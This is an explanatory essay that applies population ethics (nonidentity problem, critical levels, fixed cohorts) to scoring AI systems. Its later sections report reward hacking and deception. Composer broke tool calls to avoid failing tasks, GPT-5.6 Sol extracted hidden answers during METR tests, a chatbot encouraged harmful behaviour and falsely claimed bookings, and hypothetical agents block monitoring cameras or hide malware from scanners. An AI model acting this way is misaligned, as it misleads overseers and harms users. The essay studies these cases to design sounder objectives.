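Some philosophers accept that the second woman does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* describes two versions of this reply. David Heyd denies that anyone can compare a person's wellbeing with her non-existence, so creating her cannot make her worse off, even if her life is dreadful. David Boonin defends the reply only for lives worth living. He suggests that our intuitions mislead us because low wellbeing is usually a sign that somebody has made a person worse off, and we forget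 that in these cases it is not. The entry answers that people who fully understand the difference between having low wellbeing and being made worse off still think it wrong to use up resources that later generations will need. This answer is persuasive, though it sets one intuition against another and does not explain who is wronged.

Other philosophers think an act can wrong someone without making her worse off. In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell a man a seat because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves the man's life, but it still wrongs him. Perhaps Beth's mother similarly violates Beth's right to a better start in life. Parfit doubted this, because a person who is glad to be alive might waive such a right.

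### Including all future people

One repair is to count everyone who will ever live. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) recommends anonymity, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in the identities of the people in them. Beth at 5 is then as good as anyone else at 5, so the second woman does better by waiting, and the scorer does not need to know who would have existed otherwise. Anonymity settles comparisons between populations of the same size, but the scorer still needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

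The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, which favours larger populations. The ten original clients have 60 points between them, but 601 people with 0.1 points each have 60.1, so the total view ranks the larger group higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion because the people in the larger group have lives barely worth living.

The total view can also imply that people are replaceable. If a client at 4 dies and the agent creates someone at 5 in her place, the total rises. Singer introduces the problem with the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who argued that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. Singer replies that people who know they have a future want to go on living, and that creating new desires in somebody else does not make up for frustrating theirs. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh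 a person's desire to live, newly created desires should be able to as well.

Averaging over everyone avoids the repugnant conclusion but brings back the incentive to create people at 7. Creating people at 5 lowers the average to 5.5, even though their lives may be very good. The rule can even favour creating miserable people. Blackorby and colleagues imagine two people at 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third at −2 raises it to about −3.3.

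Averaging wellbeing also gives odd results in a variant of one of Parfit's examples. A parent can spend her resources on her disabled child, in which case the child's wellbeing is 5 and hers is 6. Or she can have a second child and spend the resources on him, in which case she and the second child are at 6 and the first child is at 0. Blackorby and colleagues add the ancient mathematician Euclid as the only other person who ever lives. If Euclid's wellbeing was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are one third and one half, so having two is better. It is hard to see why the parent's choice should depend on how happy Euclid was.

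If the average covers the whole lives of everyone who ever lives, it at least no longer rewards killing, because, as Blackorby and colleagues note, killing someone shortens their life but does not remove them from the average.

Either rule requires forecasts nobody can make. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and also to change how many are born. He will not predict whether the population will rise or fall. If the wellbeing of these extra or missing people counts, it could easily outweigh the harm of the deaths. He thinks we can be confident that global warming is bad only if we ignore changes in population.

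A scorer could compromise by giving possible people less weight. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) suggest that even someone who prefers the prior-existence view should allow for being wrong, perhaps by giving a possible person's life 10 per cent of the value of a similar existing person's. Even at that weight, preventing human extinction would often be a highly cost-effective way to do good, because so many people could live in the future.

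The discount reduces the incentive to create people but does not limit how many the agent creates. A hundred newcomers at 7 would still add 70 points, more than the ten clients' combined total. If newcomers count fully after birth, the discount also distorts the timing of help. Raising someone's life from 1 to 7 would be worth 0.6 points before her conception and 6 points afterwards, so the agent would reject a precaution that needs few resources and later use up to ten times as many for the same improvement.

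### Scoring a fixed mix of types

Instead of listing people, the scorer could list types of people, such as "first child in a household" or "person with a chronic illness", and fix how much each type counts. If $w_c$ is the weight on type $c$ and $\bar y_c$ is the mean outcome of whoever belongs to it, the score is

$$\sum_c w_c\,\bar y_c.$$

Demographers use the same method when they compare death rates in two countries as if both had the same mix of ages.

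The nearest proposal in philosophy is to compare people who fit the same description. Beth and Clare are different children, but each would be "the child this woman has". If the woman refuses to wait, whoever fits that description will be worse off than whoever would have fit it had she waited. Caspar Hare calls this "de dicto" harm. Parfit had already considered the idea and set it aside, because no familiar moral principle explains why a shared description should matter when no particular child is worse off. This is a strong objection to the proposal as an account of whom the woman wrongs, but a scorer can reply that the method only has to reward the right choices.

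Whether the second woman gets credit for waiting depends on how the types are described. If the type is "the second woman's child", waiting raises the score from 5 to 8. If the types are "child with the defect" and "child without it", waiting moves the birth from one type to the other. She then gets no credit when children with the defect always score 5 and the rest always score 8, because neither type's mean changes.

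Whether the ten newcomers raise or lower the score depends on whether they count as hard or easy. If the two types each get half the weight, the score starts at 6. If the newcomers live at 7 and count as hard, the hard mean rises from 4 to 6 and the score rises to 7. If they count as easy, the easy mean falls from 8 to about 7.3 and the score falls to about 5.7.

With a fixed mix, the score also doesn't depend on population size. It stays the same if every type doubles in number and keeps its mean, or if the agent causes a thousand more people with hard lives to be born and the hard mean stays at 4. The rule averages within each type, so adding someone who would live well but below their type's mean lowers the score.

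The method works best when the agent chooses which people will exist but not how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar restriction in theories that require an agent to bring a better-off person into existence only in place of a worse-off one. *Population ethics with thresholds*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, explains that the hard part is extending such comparisons to populations of different sizes, for instance to judge a policy that leads to a million extra people.

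### Setting a critical level

The third repair assigns a value to non-existence. The scorer chooses a critical level $c$, the lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s lifetime wellbeing, the score is

$$\sum_i (u_i-c).$$

Subtracting a constant $c$ from each person's welfare changes the agent's incentives, whereas subtracting a constant from the average for the people served did not. Each new person takes another $c$ off the total, so the agent gains by creating someone only if that person's welfare will exceed $c$.

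| Critical level | Nobody created | Ten people at 7 | Ten people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 130 | 70 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| 8 | −20 | −30 | −90 |

If the critical level is 0, this is the total view, and creating people at 1 is an improvement. If the critical level is 4, the agent should create people at 7 but not at 1, and if it is 8, the agent should create neither. Every critical level ranks newcomers at 7 above newcomers at 1, which a closed list does not do.

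The critical level is the scorer's judgement of how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. It is not the wellbeing that a person would have if she did not exist. Blackorby and colleagues insist that nobody gains by coming into existence, because someone who does not exist has no interests. In the family example, having one child is better if the critical level is above 1, and having two is better if it is below 1.

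A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the level is 4, a life at 0.1 counts as −3.9, so adding more such lives makes the total worse. However, 201 people at 4.1 still outrank ten at 6. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life at 4.1 is, so the scorer has to consider this comparison when setting the level.

The drawback is what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 4, adding one person at −5 changes the score by −9, and adding four people at 1 changes it by −12. The rule therefore ranks creating one person whose life is worse than nothing above creating four whose lives are worth living.

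Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given some basic conditions, no rule can avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, never favour adding a life not worth living, and also ignore the wellbeing of people the decision does not affect. They find rules that avoid both conclusions, but these make the parent's choice depend on Euclid again. They prefer a positive critical level and accept the sadistic conclusion.

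The scorer must also apply the critical level to whole lives, not to each year separately. Otherwise, a client who spent this year at 1 would count as −3, and the agent could raise this year's score by letting her die.

A one-sided version subtracts the amount by which each newcomer falls below a threshold and adds nothing for those above it. With a threshold of 0, the agent has a reason not to create people at −5 and no reason to create people at 7, which matches the procreation asymmetry. But it is indifferent between newcomers at 1 and at 7. Raising the threshold to 8 corrects this, because ten people at 1 now lower the score by 70 points and ten at 7 lower it by only 10. However, creating nobody doesn't lower the score at all, so the agent does best by preventing births even if the children would be happy.

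Singer meets the same problem with what he calls the debit model, in which each new desire is a debt that its satisfaction cancels. Since nobody satisfies every desire, the model implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer avoids this by adding a second kind of value, which rich and happy lives have whether or not they satisfy anyone's desires. He admits it is not easy to decide what to do when the two kinds conflict.

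### Whether a score can be neutral about newcomers

A funder can reasonably say that a closed list implies no position on population ethics when the agent has little effect on who is born. Nobody infers from a high school's graduation rate, which ignores births, that education officials think births are unimportant. But if the agent's options lead to different people, the score has to rank those options, even if only as equal. A closed list gives the newcomers' own wellbeing a weight of zero, just as a critical level of 4 gives a life at 7 a value of 3. In this sense, every choice of cohort contains a population ethic, whether or not the funder intended one. A fertility clinic scored on births per woman gets the same credit for every birth, however the child's life goes.

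Broome has a short proof that adding a person cannot always be exactly as good as adding nobody. Suppose that adding a person at wellbeing level 7 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding her at level 1. Then adding her at 7 must be exactly as good as adding her at 1. But it is better, since she is better off and nobody else is affected. So at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral, whereas most people feel neutral about a wide range.

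Defenders of neutrality can reply that adding someone within the range is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, and not exactly as good either. Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) argues that the intuition survives Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. One formal version is critical-range utilitarianism, which *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, traces to Rabinowicz. On this view, one outcome is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in a chosen range.

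If critical levels range from 2 to 8, creating ten people at 7 is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, because it raises the score by 50 at the lowest level and lowers it by 10 at the highest. Creating them at 1 is worse than creating nobody and worse than creating them at 7. This fits the common intuition much better than a closed list does.

Neutrality of this kind can cancel out real harms. Suppose the agent creates the ten people at 7 but makes each original client a point worse off. At a critical level of 2, the score still rises by 40, so the result is not worse than creating nobody and harming nobody. The agent could reduce the clients' average from 6 to just above 1 without the rule counting the result as worse. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy". *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' summary of one of his lectures, says it threatens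 to swallow up our assessments of any policy that changes the population.

Broome rejects neutrality as a claim about how good outcomes are, but he allows that it may be defensible as a claim about what people ought to do. Narveson's case is also strongest as a claim of this second kind. In a later paper, *Population and Having Children Now*, he accepts that the existence of people with good lives is normally a good thing, but holds that we have duties only to actual people. A couple may then decline to have a happy child without having to believe that the world is just as good without her. A single score cannot express this permission, because an agent that maximises the score must create the child if her life adds to it. To keep the permission, the funder needs a separate rule about which decisions over births the agent may make.

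## Whether learning systems score better by changing their users

The agents in the last section knowingly chose between populations, but a learning system can come to favour some users over others without comparing populations and without anyone intending it.

A training algorithm tries out changes to a system's behaviour and keeps the ones that raise its score, whatever the reason for the rise. Suppose a news site has 100 regular readers. Its system predicts clicks correctly 80 per cent of the time for 50 of them and 40 per cent for the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 60 per cent. If a new front page drives away 30 of the less predictable readers, accuracy among the remaining 70 rises to about 69 per cent, although the system predicts nobody's clicks any better. An algorithm that compares accuracy under the two pages after a month will keep the new one. Unlike a job centre that deliberately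 turns away weak applicants, the site can select its users without anyone knowing.

If the algorithm compares the pages on the first day, before anyone has left, it measures no gain. Whether a system learns to select its users therefore depends on both how it learns and what its designers score.

### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learning system's inputs, including its users, that the system itself causes. The system may change who its users are or what a particular user wants. Some such changes are welcome, as when a collision warning prevents crashes and the system therefore encounters fewer of them. Other researchers had already noticed that a recommender can appear to improve by losing the users it serves badly. Krueger and colleagues asked when a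 learning algorithm would exploit such shifts.

They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score, and "revealed" if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". A system "pursues" an incentive if it actually behaves that way. On the news site, an incentive to drive readers away is present because some readers are easier to predict than others. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm optimises only for the next click. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect if it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

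Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a system could do better later by doing worse now. In the first, a system guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict. This guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the first number has a variance of 1, repeating it lowers the average error per round from 2 to about 1.25.

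In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows that training has responded to the benefit of changing the next round.

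### Why an outer loop exposes the incentive

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Nothing else about the learners or how they were scored changed, but the learners now often failed the tests, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

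This "outer loop" of selection picks up a benefit of cooperating that a single learner's training misses. By the time of copying, a learner that has been cooperating is in a better position than one that has been defecting, so it is more likely to survive. To check this explanation, the researchers tried a different outer loop, which rewarded learners for their total score across rounds. It also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

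Population-based training caused failures even when it copied learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was picking up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. They showed that this can happen with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here averages the reward that follows each action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But if nine in ten moves repeat the one before, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating −0.1, so cooperating looks better. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result. Otherwise, the agent always defected.

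Companies can add an outer loop without realizing it. If a company runs several versions of a product for a month and keeps the one with the highest score, it rewards any version that has lost its difficult users, even if each version trains only on immediate clicks.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to a rival and lowers its own chance of being copied. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

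The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers shown an article they liked became more likely to return, and seeing any article increased their interest in its topic. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and changed readers' interests more. Above 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The readership typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. This can happen without any selection by the outer loop, because types that visit often have more chances to become loyal, so a small early lead grows.

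Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. As the copies of the site developed different readerships, recommendations that suited one no longer suited another. A real company would also need groups of users who did not influence each other.

All of these results come from simulations, and the researchers stress that they built the shifts in readership and interests into the news site. The results appeared only when readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiments show that a change in the training method can expose an incentive to change the users, but they cannot show how often this happens on real sites.

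### When badly served users leave

Users can also disappear without training rewarding their departure. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied systems that retrain repeatedly on whoever is still using them. If $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users from group $k$, $R_k$ is that group's average loss (how badly the system serves it) and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals, then

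$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises.

Suppose two groups each supply 1,000 new users per round, and the share of a group that leaves each round equals the system's error rate for that group. If the error rates are 10 and 40 per cent, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users. The average error rate is then 16 per cent among current users but 25 per cent among new arrivals, because users in the group with the higher error rate leave sooner.

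Retraining can then make the difference worse. Suppose a service must give everyone the same number, and half its users want 1 while the other half want −1. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the share who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. Answering 0 treats everyone equally. But if one group becomes slightly larger, retraining moves the answer towards the new average, which is closer to what that group wants, so more of its members stay. A small gap between the groups grows by about 10 per cent per round until the service gives one group what it wants.

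Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups that began at the same size. A single classifier could serve both groups well, and training initially produced it. Small random differences then accumulated, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In their main example, almost nobody from that group remained after 500 rounds.

### Protecting whoever is worst served

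Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over many possible reweightings of the current users. This is a minimax method, because it minimises a maximum. It does not need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on how small a group it should protect. In practice, training minimises

$$E\big[(\text{loss}-\eta)_+^2\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold and the plus sign means that losses below it count as zero. Suppose 90 per cent of users have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 9. Another system would give them losses of 2 and 3. The first has the lower average, 1.8 against 2.1. But with a threshold of 2, the first scores 4.9 and the second only 0.1, so training prefers the second.

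In the simulated classifier, this method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent for the group that ordinary training had lost. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it with 1,000 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets using an autocomplete system. The tweets were in African-American or Standard American English, and the systems had been trained on different mixtures of the two. The participants then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

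The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. The robust method raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 per cent. It slightly lowered both figures for the other group. The answers came from real people, but nobody left a service. The experimenters assigned the dialect, so a participant may not have spoken it.

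The method works on current users, so it cannot give more weight to someone who has already left. Its guarantee over time holds only if new members of every protected group keep arriving and the system serves them well enough that they stay. It can also mistake corrupted data or a deliberate attack for a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions.

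### Predictions that change what they predict

Research on performative prediction studies the same feedback more generally. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes or people it describes. For example, a navigation app's traffic forecasts can redirect traffic. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying model $\theta$. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two aims:

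$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\theta E_{D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\text{loss}(\theta)],\qquad
\theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_\theta E_{D(\theta)}[\text{loss}(\theta)].$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce.

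Neither aim protects users from selection. In the example with one answer for everyone, 0 is performatively stable and gives an average loss of 1. If the service always answers 1, the people who want 1 have no loss and never leave. They accumulate until the average loss approaches zero, so this answer is stable too. It is also optimal, because the service's score improves when the other group leaves.

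*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms, those whose average performance eventually matches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, converges to performative stability however the data respond. This offers some reassurance that repeated training settles down, but the resulting service may still have lost half its users. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) addresses the loss of users more directly by combining performative prediction with a robust method like that of Hashimoto and colleagues.

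Data from current users can also make a model look better than it is. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish an app's existing users from everyone who might use it. In their worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on how far such predictions can mislead, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate the limits with real data on job-training assignments, but do not test whether an app drives people away.

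A system can also make its remaining users easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a system will change users' preferences before it is deployed, and penalising unwanted changes. They judge changes partly against a counterfactual baseline, which is how users' preferences would have developed without the system. This baseline has to come from a model of users fitted to past behaviour, so errors in that model could hide manipulation.

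### Language models trained on users' reactions

Language models can learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving most others suitable advice.

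This simulation shows that a system can learn, through training, the information it would need to select users. It does not show selection itself, because nobody could leave the service. In another setting, the model came closer to avoiding hard cases. It first learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. After the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

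In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's deployed chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 per cent of messages. In a live test that randomly assigned users to different versions, the reaction rate rose by 9.7 per cent when training gave hearts a small weight and by 28 per cent when it gave them a larger one. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent although one person can send many. Even with these intervals, the smaller rise was only just significant.

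The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training had favoured farewells. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Ending conversations early can raise the share of messages that receive a heart, because fewer messages are counted. One heart in ten messages is a rate of 10 per cent, but if the conversation ends after five messages and the user still gives one heart, the rate is 20 per cent. Counting hearts per assigned user would remove this effect.

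Han and colleagues also found that a 10-point increase in the share of messages receiving hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user was active in the second week. Earning hearts may help to keep people, or people who like chatbots may both give hearts and return. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. If people seeking companionship stayed while people seeking facts left, the share of messages receiving hearts could rise further without either group becoming happier. The researchers do not report testing whether this happened.

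### Discarded failures in a coding assistant

The clearest example from a deployed system involves selecting tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, about March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. They report that they originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Training then favoured broken requests on tasks the model would probably fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score.

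Suppose the model succeeds at seven tasks, scoring 1 for each, and fails at three, scoring −1 for each. Its average is 0.4, but if it breaks its requests on the three tasks it would fail, its average over the other seven is 1. The team fixed the problem by counting broken requests as failures, as some medical trials do with patients who stop treatment.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. When the team noticed that Composer was editing less often, they changed the reward.

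Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. This is convincing for users who stay and complain, but those who give up on the product stop providing feedback, so a reward based on live responses gradually comes to reflect the people who remain.

### How to detect selection in a deployed system

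No published study appears to have shown a deployed AI system raising its score by changing who uses it. Han and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues worked with real users, but they measured messages and tasks and did not measure who left.

Companies have the data to study departures. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) describes a model that uses records from millions of users to predict how often people will return to a short-video platform over one and seven days. *State of AI* (2026) groups language-model users by when they started and finds that a few early groups keep returning to the same model for months. It attributes this to how well the model suits their work and how difficult it is to switch. These figures cannot show whether training had driven other people away.

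A company scored on how many people return has an incentive to keep difficult users, because losing any of them lowers the total. This may be why selection is less common than the simulations suggest. That incentive is weaker if difficult users cost more to serve than they bring in, or if engineers choose between versions by average satisfaction.

To detect selection, a company could randomly assign 1,000 new users to each of two versions and later ask everyone, including those who left, to rate how well their needs are met. Suppose that with the old version, 800 people stay and give an average rating of 6, while 200 leave and give an average of 5. With the new version, 600 stay and give an average of 7, while 400 leave and give an average of 4. The average among current users is one point higher with the new version, but the average for everyone assigned is 5.8 in both groups.

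This would show that the new version scored better because users left, but not that training produced this version because departures raised the score. To test that, the company could train another version on a score that departures cannot raise, and see whether the same kinds of people still leave.

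## Writing the four remedies into an AI objective

To train a system on a score that departures cannot raise, its designers have to write that score as a formula. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, and let $Y_i(\pi)$ be the outcome of person $i$ under that policy. If $S(\pi)$ is the set of people using the system at the time of scoring, the served average is

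$$J_{\text{served}}(\pi)=E\left[\frac{1}{|S(\pi)|}\sum_{i\in S(\pi)}Y_i(\pi)\right],$$

where $E$ is the expected value. Because $\pi$ affects both the outcomes and the membership, training can raise this number through either. The four remedies block or offset the effect on membership in different ways.

### A list the system cannot edit

The fixed-cohort version replaces $S(\pi)$ with a list $C$ that the designers close before training begins:

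$$J_{\text{fixed}}(\pi)=E\left[\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}Y_i(\pi)\right].$$

The designers need a list of everyone in the cohort, a way to reach all of them later (including people who have left), and a value to enter for anyone who dies.

Waiting for outcomes can take too long. If a company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, it could release up to 430 more versions while it follows a cohort for 90 days, and the results would describe a version no longer in use. Designers can train on something faster, such as today's ratings, and use the cohort as an occasional check. But then the incentive to choose whom to serve returns during training, and the check detects it only afterwards.

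A company's database usually holds accounts rather than people, so a system that can close, merge or create accounts can edit its own cohort. Somebody else should therefore keep a copy of the cohort list that the system cannot change.

Even with a secure list, the system may be able to interfere with how the scorer measures outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) simulated a simple case in *MONA*. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both boxes in, scoring twice. A chatbot that decides when to show users a satisfaction survey has a similar opportunity.

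A system can also change what people want, so that they sincerely give it higher ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system is scored on the ratings Bob gives at the time, its total is positive from the third showing onwards, although Bob never leaves the list.

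Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the designers recorded those preferences, the system would be rewarded for keeping him a believer even after he began to have doubts. A fixed cohort therefore works best with outcomes that the system cannot easily produce just by persuading people, such as finding a job or passing an exam set by someone else.

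### Refusals, abandoned runs and cheating

AI developers often score systems on tasks instead of people, and a system can avoid a hard task by refusing it, abandoning it or breaking the rules. Under intention-to-treat accounting, every assigned task stays in the denominator. If the designers assign $N$ tasks, and $V_i$ is 1 for a valid attempt and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$J_{\text{assigned}}(\pi)=E\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,Y_i(\pi)\right].$$

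This formula also gives every invalid attempt a score of zero, which drug regulators would call a composite strategy. The designers need to log each task when they assign it, because a log of finished tasks would leave out the abandoned ones.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the scorer counts the six cheating runs as failures, 50 per cent if it discards them, and 80 per cent if it counts them as successes.

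METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had to make this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer to a task.

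| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

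The first and last rows resemble the Manski bounds for people nobody could trace, because they assume the worst and the best about every disputed run. The true figure depends on how many of those tasks the model could have solved honestly, which we can't tell from a run in which it cheated.

The purpose of the test determines which row is the cautious one. A customer who wants honest work and a company deciding what to reward in training should both use the lowest figure. But a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would be unwise to rely on that figure, since a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it without cheating. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, but it based this on other test results and the long-term trend.

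As a training signal, the rule penalises only detected cheating. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and cheating succeeds unless the scorer catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Cheating is then more likely to succeed than honesty whenever $1-q>p$, so harder tasks need better detection. On a task with a 10 per cent chance of honest success, the scorer would have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheating to remove the incentive.

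Training against a detector can also make cheating harder to find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to earn money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If training penalises only what the scanner finds, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

The designers must also decide whether to count tasks or attempts, just as IVF success can be measured per patient or per treatment cycle. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, a system that can try ten times solves about 89 per cent of its tasks. Either figure may be useful, but a system that decides which attempts enter the log can report 89 per cent as its success rate per attempt.

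### When declining is the right answer

Counting every refusal as a failure rewards a system for guessing when it does not know the answer. If a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by refusing the other 40 and 70 on average by guessing.

| How the scorer counts "I don't know" | Answers everything | Declines the 40 uncertain questions |
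|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 70% | 60% |
| Left out of the average | 70% | 100% |
| As half a correct answer | 70% | 80% |

The first rule rewards guessing. The second rewards honesty in this case, but it would also give a perfect score to a model that answered only its easiest question.

Scoring a declined question between a wrong answer and a correct one avoids both extremes. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a declined question $a$, answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above $a$. A scorer can set the same threshold by keeping 1 for a correct answer, giving 0 for a declined question and subtracting $a/(1-a)$ for a wrong answer. For example, a threshold of 75 per cent requires a penalty of three points per error.

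The choice of $a$ should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model should need more confidence to recommend a drug dose than to name the director of a film. The scorer faces a similar decision when assigning a value to death. Reporting how many questions a model declined is also useful, because when $a$ is one half, a model that declines everything scores 50 per cent.

A refusal can also be correct, as when someone asks for help with a crime. The scorer should then give it full marks, but a person or a separate system has to decide in advance which requests should be refused. If the model decides, it can label its hardest tasks as harmful and get full marks for refusing them.

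### When the system writes its own risk record

The risk-adjusted objective subtracts a predicted outcome $\hat e(X_i)$, based on a person's recorded features $X_i$:

$$J_{\text{risk}}(\pi)=E\left[\frac{1}{|S(\pi)|}\sum_{i\in S(\pi)}\big(Y_i(\pi)-\hat e(X_i)\big)\right].$$

To fit the prediction, designers need the features and outcomes of many similar people, preferably people whom other systems served. But if the system records the features itself, $X_i$ also depends on $\pi$, so training can raise the score by changing what the system records.

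Suppose a customer-service chatbot labels each case as simple or complex before handling it. In past data, 90 per cent of simple cases and 50 per cent of complex ones were solved. Labelling a simple case as complex raises that case's adjusted score by 0.4, while solving every simple case would raise the average score for those cases by only 0.1. Insurers that upcode have to pay people to search medical records, but a chatbot can change a label at almost no cost.

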